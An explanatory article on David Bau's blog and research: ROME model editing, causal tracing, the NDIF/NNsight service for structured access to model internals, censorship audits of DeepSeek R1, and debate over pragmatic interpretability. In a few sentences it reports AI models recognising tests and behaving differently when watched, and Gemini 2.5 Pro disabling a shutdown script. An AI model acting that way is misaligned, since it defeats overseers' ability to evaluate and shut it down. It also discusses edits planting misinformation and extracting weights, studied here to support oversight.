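# David Bau's blog on interpretability, model editing and open AI science

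## David Bau, his blog and the research behind it

David Bau is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston who studies neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators. He works in interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. He co-wrote the 2022 paper that introduced ROME, a method for changing one fact in a language model without retraining it. He also directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service for studying the internals of very large models. On his personal blog, which he has kept since 2003, he argues that people must be able to look inside the AI systems they use. Since December 2025 he has extended the argument to large programs that AI writes.

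Bau came to research after two decades as an engineer. According to his online CV, he studied mathematics at Harvard and earned a master's degree at Cornell. At Microsoft in the 1990s, he built core parts of the programmable engine in Internet Explorer. He worked at Google from 2004 to 2015, where he created the messaging service Google Talk and later led teams on Image Search. He then went to MIT for a doctorate, which he finished in 2021 with the thesis *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, and joined Northeastern the next year.

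### The blog

The earliest post in the archive dates from 10 November 2003 and concerns XML, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Bau (2003), in *XML Best Practices*, argued that the format's one essential virtue is that people can read it as well as machines. When a network of systems breaks, an ordinary developer can open the messages in a text editor and see what went wrong. His closing advice was to "let your XML show." The post already shows a taste for systems that people can open and read, though it would be a stretch to find a programme for AI in it.

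Much of what followed is practical programming, mixed with politics and family history. For example, *Random Seeds, Coded Hints, and Quintillions* (Bau, 2010) offers a small random-number generator for web pages. Readers used the comments to get help with the code. When one asked what licence covered it, Bau had posted a version under an open-source licence within two days. Others reported bugs and suggested patches, and he kept adding updates until 2014. The blog's comments also attract spam. One comment on his 2024 essay on openness began by praising the article and then advertised two-bedroom villas. Bau replied four months later that it was evidence of AI "polluting the information streams of the internet."

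Some earlier entries share their titles with his research papers. The essays that argue about AI, or play with it, come mostly from the last two years. The front page, as Bau (2026) had it in late November, gives this order:

- *The Right Kind of Openness for AI* (March 2024): the choice between "open" and "closed" AI is a false one.
- *The Two Merchants* (October 2025): a parable about magic lamps, one of which grants wishes that its owner never spoke.
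- *A Halloween Investment Thought* (October 2025): a joke that AI shares are rising because ChatGPT has convinced investors of their own genius.
- *In Defense of Curiosity* (December 2025): a reply to the researcher Neel Nanda's call for a "pragmatic" interpretability, by way of Venetian glassmaking.
- *Vibe Coding* (December 2025): Bau uses AI to rework a fractal viewer he had posted in 2009.
- *AGI Break Room* (January 2026): a comic sketch with AI systems as office workers.
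- *The Art of Wanting* (January 2026): on defining artificial general intelligence by the economic value of its work.
- *Does Computer Science Still Exist?* (March 2026): thoughts prompted by an AI system that translated an old computer game overnight.
- *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (April 2026): praise for the AI company Anthropic, and its head Dario Amodei, for holding back a powerful model.
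- *The Teleport Contest* (May 2026): an open competition to translate the game NetHack, 442,901 lines of code, into JavaScript.
- *Hunting Zombies* (July 2026): code that nobody has read poses the same problem as a neural network.
- *In Math We Trust* (November 2026): a program with a mathematical proof of correctness can still do the wrong thing if no human understands it.
- *One Unthinkable Thought* (November 2026): against the prediction of Bill Gates and others that AI will be beyond human understanding.

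The audience in the comments is small. The last of these essays had drawn 19 comments by late November, and *Hunting Zombies* had none.

### Weights, activations and who can see them

Nearly everything Bau argues depends on the distinction between a model's weights and its activations. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together determine how it behaves, and they stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes a particular input, so a question about Seattle and a question about soup produce different activations from the same weights. Researchers who want to know what some part of a model does can use an intervention, which means changing weights or activations on purpose and observing what happens to the output.

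Who can do this depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, and record or overwrite anything inside it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, which returns answers to prompts but doesn't give access to the internals. Open-weight models have become important, and Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* describes Chinese laboratories closing the capability gap with models that cost less than the top American ones.

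### Finding a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues investigated where a language model stores a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, and whether they could overwrite it there. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters.

A model of this kind splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers, its hidden state. Every layer of the network adds something to that state:

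$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which carries information from earlier tokens. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on one token at a time. The model predicts the next word from the last token's state after the last layer.

The method for finding the fact, causal tracing, takes three runs over the same prompt:

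1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt about the Space Needle with "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation proceed.

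If that single clean state brings "Seattle" back, it carries information that matters for the answer. The measure is the indirect effect,

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where $o$ is the right answer, $P_*[o]$ is its probability in the corrupted run and the first term is its probability once the state is back in place. The researchers repeated the third run for each token and layer, and averaged over 1,000 facts.

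On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. States just before the output also had strong effects, as expected so close to the answer, but the effect in the middle layers was a new finding. It seemed to come mainly from the MLPs, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Meng and colleagues checked this by restoring earlier states while keeping the MLPs frozen in their corrupted condition. The states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which did not happen when attention was frozen instead.

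From this they hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers look up what the model has learned about a subject as it processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

### Rewriting it

If an MLP works as a lookup table, someone who understands the table should be able to write a new entry into it. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is an attempt to do that. Bau had tried a version of the idea on image generators in 2020. The algebra is simpler for language models.

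The MLP's second weight matrix, $W$, takes one vector in and gives another out. Treat the input as a key $k$ that stands for the subject, and the output $v = Wk$ as the value the model has stored under it. The aim is a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns a chosen value $v_*$ for one key $k_*$ and disturbs the other entries as little as possible. The solution has a closed form:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

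The vector $\Lambda$ is the gap between the value the edit should produce and the value the matrix produces now, multiplied by a scaling factor. The matrix $C$, estimated in advance from Wikipedia text, summarises how keys usually vary and steers the change away from directions that many other subjects use. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the old value and leaves exactly $v_*$. The method gets its name from the added term, which is a column times a row and therefore a matrix of rank one.

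A two-dimensional example shows the side effects. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, and let $W$ double the first coordinate of a vector and leave the second unchanged. The key $(1, 0)$ then returns $(2, 0)$, which can stand for "Seattle". To make it return $(0, 3)$, for "Paris", the formula gives $\Lambda = (-2, 3)$. The edited matrix returns $(0, 3)$ for that key, and it still returns $(0, 1)$ for the unrelated key $(0, 1)$. But the edit also changes the output for subjects with similar keys. For example, the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ used to return $(1.2, 0.8)$ and now returns $(0, 2.6)$.

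Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps. First, the researchers compute $k_*$ by running the model on "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random snippets of text and averaging the vectors that reach $W$ at the subject's last token. Next, they find $v_*$ by searching for an MLP output that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris". The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. Finally, they apply the formula to one matrix in one layer, leaving every other weight unchanged.

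Getting a model to repeat one sentence is easy, so Meng and colleagues built a harder test. CounterFact contains 21,919 false statements that a model finds improbable before the edit. Each comes with rewordings, to see whether the new fact generalises, and with prompts about neighbouring subjects whose facts should not move. The scores for GPT-2 XL, on 7,500 of these records, are percentages:

| Method | New fact | Rewordings | Neighbours intact | Combined score |
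|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the edit) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The other methods failed on rewordings, damaged the neighbours, or did both. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME's combined score was 91.5. These are good results, but the test is easier than it looks, because an edit passes the first two columns if the model rates "Paris" as more probable than "Seattle", even if it wouldn't say "Paris". Fifteen volunteers compared text generated after edits by ROME and by limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they also found it somewhat less fluent.

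The paper acknowledges that ROME changes only one fact at a time, and in only one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. An edited model also generates false details that fit the edit. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with the first vaccine. The paper also warns that people could use the same technique to plant misinformation.

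### How the claim fared

ROME claimed both that its edits work and that their success confirms where the model stores its facts. The second claim has held up less well. In the original experiments, edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had pointed, and ROME presented this match as confirmation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether tracing results predict which layer is best to edit, and found that they are almost no help in choosing one.

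The two results are compatible. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough new vector can override the old answer even if it enters at a layer where the old answer never was. A successful edit shows that a fact can be written at a given layer, but not that the model had been reading it from there. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. So the tracing measurements still show which activations matter for an answer, but the edits are now weak evidence about where facts are stored. Later users of ROME have dropped the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests ROME and other editors on moral judgements instead of facts, uses the default layer from a software library.

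The main experiments in that 2026 evaluation still use GPT-2 XL, with a smaller trial of ROME on Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023. Results from these models are limited evidence of how well editing would work in the largest current systems. However, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) extended ROME to a different design, applying it to several of the matrices in Mamba, a language model built without the attention mechanism.

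ROME's formula allows later edits to disturb earlier ones. The method estimates $C$ once, from ordinary text, and never adds the edited subjects to it. A second edit with key $k_2$ therefore shifts the output for the first key $k_1$ by $\Lambda_2 (C^{-1}k_2)^T k_1$, which need not be zero. These shifts may be harmless individually but can accumulate over thousands of edits. Meng, Bau and three co-authors developed a successor, MEMIT, to insert many facts at once.

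Edits also leave detectable traces in a model's weights. Because ROME adds multiples of a single row to every row of a matrix, it changes how similar the rows are to one another. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to work out which layer was edited, and uses the altered matrix to identify what kind of fact changed. This matters for the worry about misinformation because an inspector could detect a tampered model without knowing which question to ask it, though they would need access to the weights.

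Causal tracing saves and replaces activations at every layer, and ROME rewrites a weight matrix. Neither can be done through a service that only exchanges text. The researchers could do the work because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were open to download. By 2023 the most capable models were closed, and the open ones were growing too large for most university laboratories to run. In January of that year Bau gave several talks on ROME and model editing. In March he spoke to students at MIT and Harvard on "AI Safety and the Need for National Deep Inference infrastructure". A list of talks doesn't record motives, but the order makes sense, because his method required access to a model's internals and researchers were losing that access to the models that mattered most.

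## 2024: a middle way between open and closed AI models

In a short blog post on 28 March 2024, *The Right Kind of Openness for AI*, Bau argued that the industry was presenting a false choice between "open" and "closed" AI, and that each side started from a good point and drew the wrong conclusion. He agreed with companies that keep their models closed that people will misuse AI and that the theft of a large model's weights carries geopolitical risks, but he objected that they imply the only remedy is a service that hides everything inside the model. He also agreed with advocates of open models, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, that transparency and competition bring large benefits, but said they were wrong to assume that publishing a model's weights guarantees those benefits.

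Bau thought neither open nor closed models were enough, because the industry had learned how to create AI without learning how it works. Training produces systems far more complex than any earlier software, and no human has examined that complexity. He therefore saw the long-term risk as "our ignorance about the limitations, capabilities, and societal impacts of AI". He wanted standards and services that would give companies a reason to be transparent, without ruling out either open or closed models.

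The post stops there and refers readers to a talk and a paper. The fullest written version of the argument is a July 2024 memo, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*. In it, Bau argues that too few kinds of people study the largest systems when models are closed, and that a company can't take back an open model once it is released. His example of the second problem is the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people used to make sexual images of children. By then the weights had spread so widely that its developer, Stability AI, had no practical way to stop it.

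This example doesn't fit well with the claim that ignorance is the main danger. Nobody needed to study an image generator's internals to foresee that people would make abusive images with it, and the capability that caused the harm could not be withdrawn. Bau therefore has to address both ignorance and irreversibility, and solving one could make the other worse.

His proposal for both is structured access, a service that lets outsiders study or change a model's internals without holding a copy of its weights. He did not originate the idea, and he credits Bucknall and Trager (2023), who investigated in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* what access outside researchers need when developers restrict their releases. He added working software, a public service to run it on, and an argument about resilience.

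### What a hotel in Zurich could and couldn't do

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Bau landed in Zurich that day to find the airport closed and his hotel's management system down. He rewrote his upcoming talk around what he saw, and it became *Resilience and Interpretability* (2024).

The talk distinguishes reliability, robustness and resilience. Reliability is good performance on average, which developers pursue with tests and benchmarks. Robustness is good performance against an adversary or rare case that somebody has thought of, which developers pursue by attacking their own systems and patching the flaws. Resilience is the ability of a whole system, including its people, to adapt when something happens that nobody foresaw. Even if the hotel's software had run reliably for twenty years and every known flaw had been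 patched, the guests would still have been stuck in the lobby.

By the afternoon the staff had recovered a good deal by assigning rooms on paper, opening doors with a master key, and taking payments on a separate card system. But Bau's lights came on every hour and his heating went off, and the front desk couldn't help because the staff didn't understand what the system was doing and safety rules kept them from cutting the power. Bau concluded from this contrast that resilience requires people to understand what the automated system does, have the means to change or replace it, and have permission to act.

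He then applied each condition to AI. Interpretability provides the understanding, and model editing, as in ROME, provides some of the control. For example, one image generator drew all doctors as similar-looking men, so his group found a vector that gave an even mix of men and women and wrote it into the model. Power is the hardest to provide because one company usually controls both a large model's training and its later adaptation. He put the training at about $100 million of electricity, while the adaptation might cost $1,000.

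The hotel example is a better argument for resilience than for interpretability. The staff got guests into their rooms because they understood the job and had a master key, and they didn't need to inspect the software. By the same reasoning, a hospital or bank becomes more resilient if it stays able to work without AI, whether or not anyone can read the model's activations. Interpretability matters most where there is no such fallback, as with the lights.

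### How the service works

Publishing a model's weights doesn't give most researchers the means to run it. Bau told his audience that Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model that Meta was about to release, would take up 1.6 terabytes and need about $2 million of hardware, even for a small experiment. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, including Bau, looked for the effect of such barriers in 184 interpretability papers. They scored the largest open-weight model in each paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available. Cost is a plausible reason, but the survey can't separate it from habit or the convenience of small models.

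NNsight is the software a researcher writes experiments in, and NDIF is the service that runs them on large models. An experiment goes through four steps:

1. The researcher writes ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks. It names a model, a prompt, and the layers to read or change. The researcher's own computer needs only an outline of the model, without the weights.
2. NNsight doesn't run this code at once. It records the code as an "intervention graph", a list of which values to take from the model, what to calculate from them, and where to put the results back.
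3. NDIF receives the graph and inserts it into the computation of a model that it already has in memory. If several machines share the model, each gets the whole graph and applies it to its own portion of the weights.
4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph can't contain loops, so an experiment can't use a later layer's output to change an earlier layer in the same run. Within that limit, researchers can do nearly anything they could do on their own machine, including causal tracing. Many people can also share one copy of the model, because each experiment changes only its own run.

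Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a short example that runs Llama 3.1 8B on the prompt "The truth is the". At the final token, the code sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 to 10. These neurons are part of the input to the last matrix of the MLP, which is where ROME reads its key. The code saves the model's output and looks up the most probable next word. The intervention inverts the meaning of the output, so that the model produces "lie", for example, instead of "truth". It takes three lines, and adding `remote=True` to one of them sends the work to NDIF.

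The example shows that forcing these three activations to a high value can reverse an answer, but not that the model normally uses them to represent falsehood. To test that, a researcher would want to set other neurons to 10 for comparison and check what values these three usually take. Such checks take little extra work when the model is already running, which is a large part of the case for a shared service.

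NDIF also saves researchers time. On an ordinary computing cluster, a researcher has to load the model first, and larger models take longer to load. NDIF removes that wait, and for models of 3 billion parameters or more it also ran the tested intervention faster than the cluster did. Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, generated plain text about as fast as NDIF but was much slower for interventions, because it had to send hidden states to the researcher's machine and back.

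### Could someone steal the weights?

A closed developer's first worry would be theft, because researchers who can run their own code where the weights are hosted could try to download the weights as a "result". Bau answers in a footnote to the memo that a host can forbid this by contract and also limit how much data leaves the service. A tight limit wouldn't hamper researchers, who do their calculations inside the service and need to download very little. Stealing the weights would take the combined download allowance of all users for "many months or years".

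The following numbers are an illustration and don't describe NDIF's actual settings. Suppose a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, and the host lets 10 gigabytes a day leave the service, counting all users together. Then

$$\text{time to copy} = \frac{2{,}000\ \text{GB}}{10\ \text{GB per day}} = 200\ \text{days},$$

and that is if the thief has the whole allowance and nobody else downloads anything. An activation vector of 16,000 numbers, at the same precision, takes up 32 kilobytes. Honest users could therefore still download about 300,000 such vectors a day between them.

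The limit in the footnote is a reasonable defence against bulk copying through the service, but it only slows theft, so somebody has to be watching for it. A thief willing to accept a less precise copy, at half a byte per weight, could extract the same model in 50 days. The limit also doesn't stop attackers who break into the host by another route, or competitors who train their own model on a closed model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Access to activations might make distillation easier, because it gives competitors more than text to imitate.

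### Would closed developers take part?

Bau argued to closed developers that businesses would invest more in building on a model if they could see into it and control it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues called their lack of access to models such as GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation, and encouraged the companies to adopt the system. Anthropic had already built an internal tool, Garçon, that let its staff inspect large models remotely. Garçon ran arbitrary code and gave each user a separate copy of the model, so it wasn't suitable for outside users, but its existence suggests that incentives are the main obstacle to adoption.

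Developers have weak incentives to open their models' internals, since much of the benefit would go to the public. They would risk leaks, and rivals could learn from what outsiders published. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also caution that transparency could help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities.

In March 2025, Bau and three co-authors from the interpretability company Goodfire, the non-profit laboratory Transluce and MIT answered a federal call for advice on the White House's AI Action Plan. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025), they asked for steady funding of projects such as NDIF, computing resources reserved for interpretability, and a working group on standards at NIST, the US standards agency. Bau directed NDIF, so he had an obvious interest in the first request.

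The emphasis had also moved from society's ability to cope with surprises, which he wrote about in 2024, to American dominance. He and his co-authors pointed out that researchers who wanted to know how "reasoning" models work were studying the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, because OpenAI gave no access to the internals of its own models. They also compared the closed AI companies to AOL, which once controlled internet access for millions of Americans and lost out to companies that made the open web useful.

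To address the fear of copying, they proposed "open inference". A web company keeps the code on its servers secret, but anyone can read the code that reaches the browser. Likewise, a developer could keep its weights and training methods private while letting outsiders work on the model's calculations inside a secure service. The web analogy helps show what would be public. The analogy with AOL is weaker because it implies that closed companies will lose, and by August 2026 Stanford HAI still described American models as the highest-performing.

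Closed developers have offered outsiders other kinds of support. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists free credits from Anthropic, usually $1,000, for safety researchers to use its ordinary service, and a public OpenAI service for training its models further. Anthropic came closest to what Bau wants when it gave one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, employee-level access. But that was a favour to a trusted individual, and other researchers can't rely on it to develop a field.

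Demand for deeper access has grown. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that testing a model's outputs is no longer enough to assess dangers such as deception, because models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Apollo's business is evaluating frontier models, so it stands to gain from deeper access, but its reason is strong and supports Bau's view that outsiders must see the internals. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has held workshops on how outside evaluators could get secure access to closed models.

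A US government programme might go further. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a joint effort by the military research agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's AI centre, with interpretability as one of its three areas. After a January workshop with eight frontier companies, the programme promises university researchers "access to frontier-scale compute and models". This could mean access to activations or only a large allowance of prompts. One of the programme's research challenges is to trace the causes of an AI system's failures without seeing its internals, so the planners evidently expect at least some closed models to stay closed. As of late 2026, no developer of closed models appears to offer outside researchers a general service comparable to NDIF.

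### Dependence on the host

Even if a developer agreed, researchers would depend on whoever ran the service, who could choose the models, watch the experiments and end access. Bau anticipated part of this problem. In the memo, he envisages several hosts, including neutral ones that don't compete with developers or their customers, and the 2025 submission calls for "a stable and neutral access structure". Anyone can also install NNsight on their own hardware, and the code for running an NDIF service is public.

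This is a good reply for open-weight models, because a researcher who loses access to NDIF can run the same experiment elsewhere. It is much weaker for a closed model, because the software would be portable but the model could run only where its developer allowed it.

Bau's memo lists automatic model updates among the safety benefits of hosting, since a host could fix a dangerous model quickly. But these updates make the difficulty worse, because a scientist needs last year's model to repeat last year's experiment. A host could keep old versions for research, but it would then have to keep running the models it had judged dangerous. Downloaded weights avoid this problem, but nobody can withdraw them.

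### Would full openness be better?

Supporters of open weights have a simpler answer to dependence, which they had to defend in July 2026, when the US government was considering limits on Chinese open models. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing those models would be a "big problem for doing research." On 24 July Microsoft and other companies published a letter against restrictions. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed, eventually including OpenAI. The signatories argued that open weights let a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Anthropic didn't sign. Its head, Dario Amodei, warned that models could be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said the company had never advocated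 a ban on open weights.

These are close to the positions Bau had described two years earlier, and his objections to both still apply. Open weights let outsiders investigate a model, but no one can recall the weights once they are released, and the best open models have become harder to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the Llama model that Bau said needed $2 million of hardware.

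James Landay of Stanford HAI, by contrast, wants developers to publish their training data and code as well as their weights. He calls releasing weights alone "open distribution", and argues that without the data, researchers can't study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions. Bau's proposal has this gap because it leaves training private. NDIF lets users load checkpoints, versions of a model saved partway through training, if the developer has released them, but checkpoints don't reveal the data. Bau doesn't seem to have answered Landay's objection directly.

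The alternatives differ in what they give outsiders and what they let a developer take back:

| Arrangement | Outsiders see activations | Outsiders see training data | Developer can withdraw the model | Who must run the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | No | No | Yes | Developer |
| Published weights | Yes | No | No | Each user, or a shared host |
| Published weights, data and code | Yes | Yes | No | Each user, or a shared host |
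| Closed model on a service like NDIF | Yes | No | Yes | Developer or neutral host |

Landay's proposal is better for science when a model is safe to release, though models too large for a university to run would still need something like NDIF. Bau's is better when a release would be dangerous, provided the developer cooperates. So far NDIF has shown that a shared host works for published weights, but the middle way itself, in the last row of the table, has not been tried at scale.

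### NDIF in 2026

NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for the project. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists a four-year agreement that began in May 2024. NSF has so far committed $6,191,643 under that agreement, up from an initial $1,609,400. The computers are at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use them for free. People who don't write code can run experiments through a website.

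The models NDIF offers are ageing. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists three sizes of Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* adds OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B, an image generator, and GPT-J, which Meng and colleagues edited in 2022. These are large by academic standards, but none is among the leading models of 2026. Hardware is one likely reason. NDIF's biggest machine has eight Nvidia H200 chips, with about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, while Kimi K3 would need 1.4 terabytes for its weights alone, even at half a byte per weight. The gap Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured between the models researchers study and the best available has probably not closed.

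NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that use the service or NNsight, over 1,200 members in its online forum, and users at more than 100 universities and laboratories. The paper count overstates reliance on the shared computers because it includes work that used NNsight without them, but it is good evidence that the software has become a common tool in the field.

The essay has no comparable record. The only comments on the post are the villa advertisement and Bau's reply to it. The post did not lead to NDIF either. Bau was lecturing on the need for such a service a year before the post, and the grant began within about two months of it, so the application almost certainly came first.

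*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by one of its policy fellows, cites Bau's policy submission twice in support of interpretability and credits it with the proposal for a NIST working group. The AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, which became AI Forge. This overlaps with what Bau and his co-authors had requested, but others were also lobbying for interpretability, and the plan's wording doesn't show that the idea came from Bau's submission.

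## 2025: what research into AI internals is for

In January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek R1 was released and weeks before Bau cited it in his policy submission, he and Rager audited the model. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out working text before it answers. *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025) used that text to test whether R1 had no information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, as its answers indicated, and to find out what other topics it avoided.

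They wrote the first words of the model's working text and let it continue. When the opening implied that R1 remembered the events, it described the protests, the declaration of martial law and casualties in the thousands. When the opening implied that R1 had a list of subjects to avoid, it wrote out a list. The English list included Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and independence for Tibet and Taiwan. The list was broader in Chinese, covering any misconduct by the government or the Communist Party.

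Rager and Bau stressed that they hadn't suggested these topics. But their question was about Tiananmen, which strongly hinted at the others, and a model trained on text about Chinese censorship could produce such a list even if nobody had trained it to follow one. They cautioned that they did not yet understand how the lists related to the model's behaviour.

### From one model to a search method

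A follow-up paper in May tested that relation. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, including Bau, 2025) searched five models for topics they refuse to discuss. A program used each topic it found to find more, much as a web crawler follows links. It then had the model write six requests for help with the topic and try to answer them. It counted the topic as forbidden only if the model refused at least half the time.

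To measure how much the search missed, the researchers needed a model whose forbidden topics were known. They used Tulu-3-8B, a small open model whose developers had published its safety training data, which covers 36 topics. The paper's abstract reports that the search found 31 of them, but the breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the stated recall of 83%. Asking Tulu directly for its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the search added little there. It was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama retrained to reason, where it found topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had missed.

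Rager and colleagues also noticed that this model often ended its working text as soon as it began. The pattern appeared in 96% of refusals, but only 60% of the responses that showed it were refusals. Half the sample were refusals, so about 64% of the other answers must have shown it too. When they forced the pattern on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, including one about types of tea. The empty working text is therefore a weak sign of refusal and does little to cause it, even though it looks like a trace of censorship.

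The most useful result concerned R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. The model appeared uncensored both in Perplexity's tests, which used a fixed set of questions, and in the new search at full precision. But when the researchers stored its weights as 8-bit numbers, a common way to fit a model onto cheaper hardware, they again found refusals that matched the Party's positions, which a developer who tested only the original model would miss.

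Rager and Bau presented their audit as a case for looking inside AI, but the method in both studies works on a model's text and doesn't need its activations. Rager and colleagues could use it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, because Anthropic's service let users write the start of a response. DeepSeek's open weights made the audit easier and meant that no company could block users from doing this. Still, the findings are better evidence for giving auditors more control over a model's text than for giving them access to its internals.

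In *A 'Wake-up Call' for AI* (5 February 2025), published within a week of the first audit, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy used the audit's findings to argue for transparency requirements on advanced AI. The group credited unnamed "researchers" and left out their main caution, describing the list as topics that DeepSeek's developers had trained it to avoid. It didn't propose a specific rule.

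### The case for pragmatism

The audits addressed a specific question about models that people were using. Much interpretability research has no such target, and on 1 December 2025 a prominent team at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this was a mistake (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead choose problems by how much solving them would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well.

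They gave several reasons, and thought the strongest was that the new approach seemed to be having an impact. Newer models also behaved in ways worth studying, but most existing techniques struggled with that behaviour. Finally, the ambitious work had made disappointing progress. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can try to label. The team improved the standard measure of progress, which was how accurately the features reproduced the original activations, but couldn't say how much the improvement mattered. They learned more by trying the tool on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't. The tool was useful for finding things that nobody was looking for.

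Nanda and colleagues therefore want every project to have a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress towards a larger goal. Their leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests because it was good at recognising when it was being tested. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues doubt that the subtraction itself pushed the model towards misbehaviour. Lindsey's team had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the field's extensive work on them.

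They also advise trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

A researcher may still explore out of curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, but must then find a test that the new insight can pass. If there isn't one, the researcher should normally move on, with at most one extension. Nanda and colleagues give substantial weight to AGI arriving within two to five years, which makes early results more valuable to them. They would want frequent tests even if AGI were twenty years away, because they think research with feedback moves faster.

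They concede that the most important insights may come from undirected work, and that their team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they believe curiosity-driven work already attracts more researchers than its results justify, so the next researcher should usually choose something more practical.

### Bau's three purposes

Bau was among those who commented on a draft of that post. The organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked for his opinion of it, and he turned his short talk into a blog post. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, divides his laboratory's research by purpose:

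- **Detecting deception** means finding gaps between a model's output and what it represents internally. Bau calls this the most pragmatic purpose. He cites the forbidden-topics paper, but wonders whether censorship amounts to lying. A lie requires an intent to create a false belief, so he also points to research on how models represent what other people believe.
- **Expanding human understanding** is the purpose he considers most important. His worry is that AI will "make us all dumb", and he thinks the field does too little about it. He recommends a paper by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.
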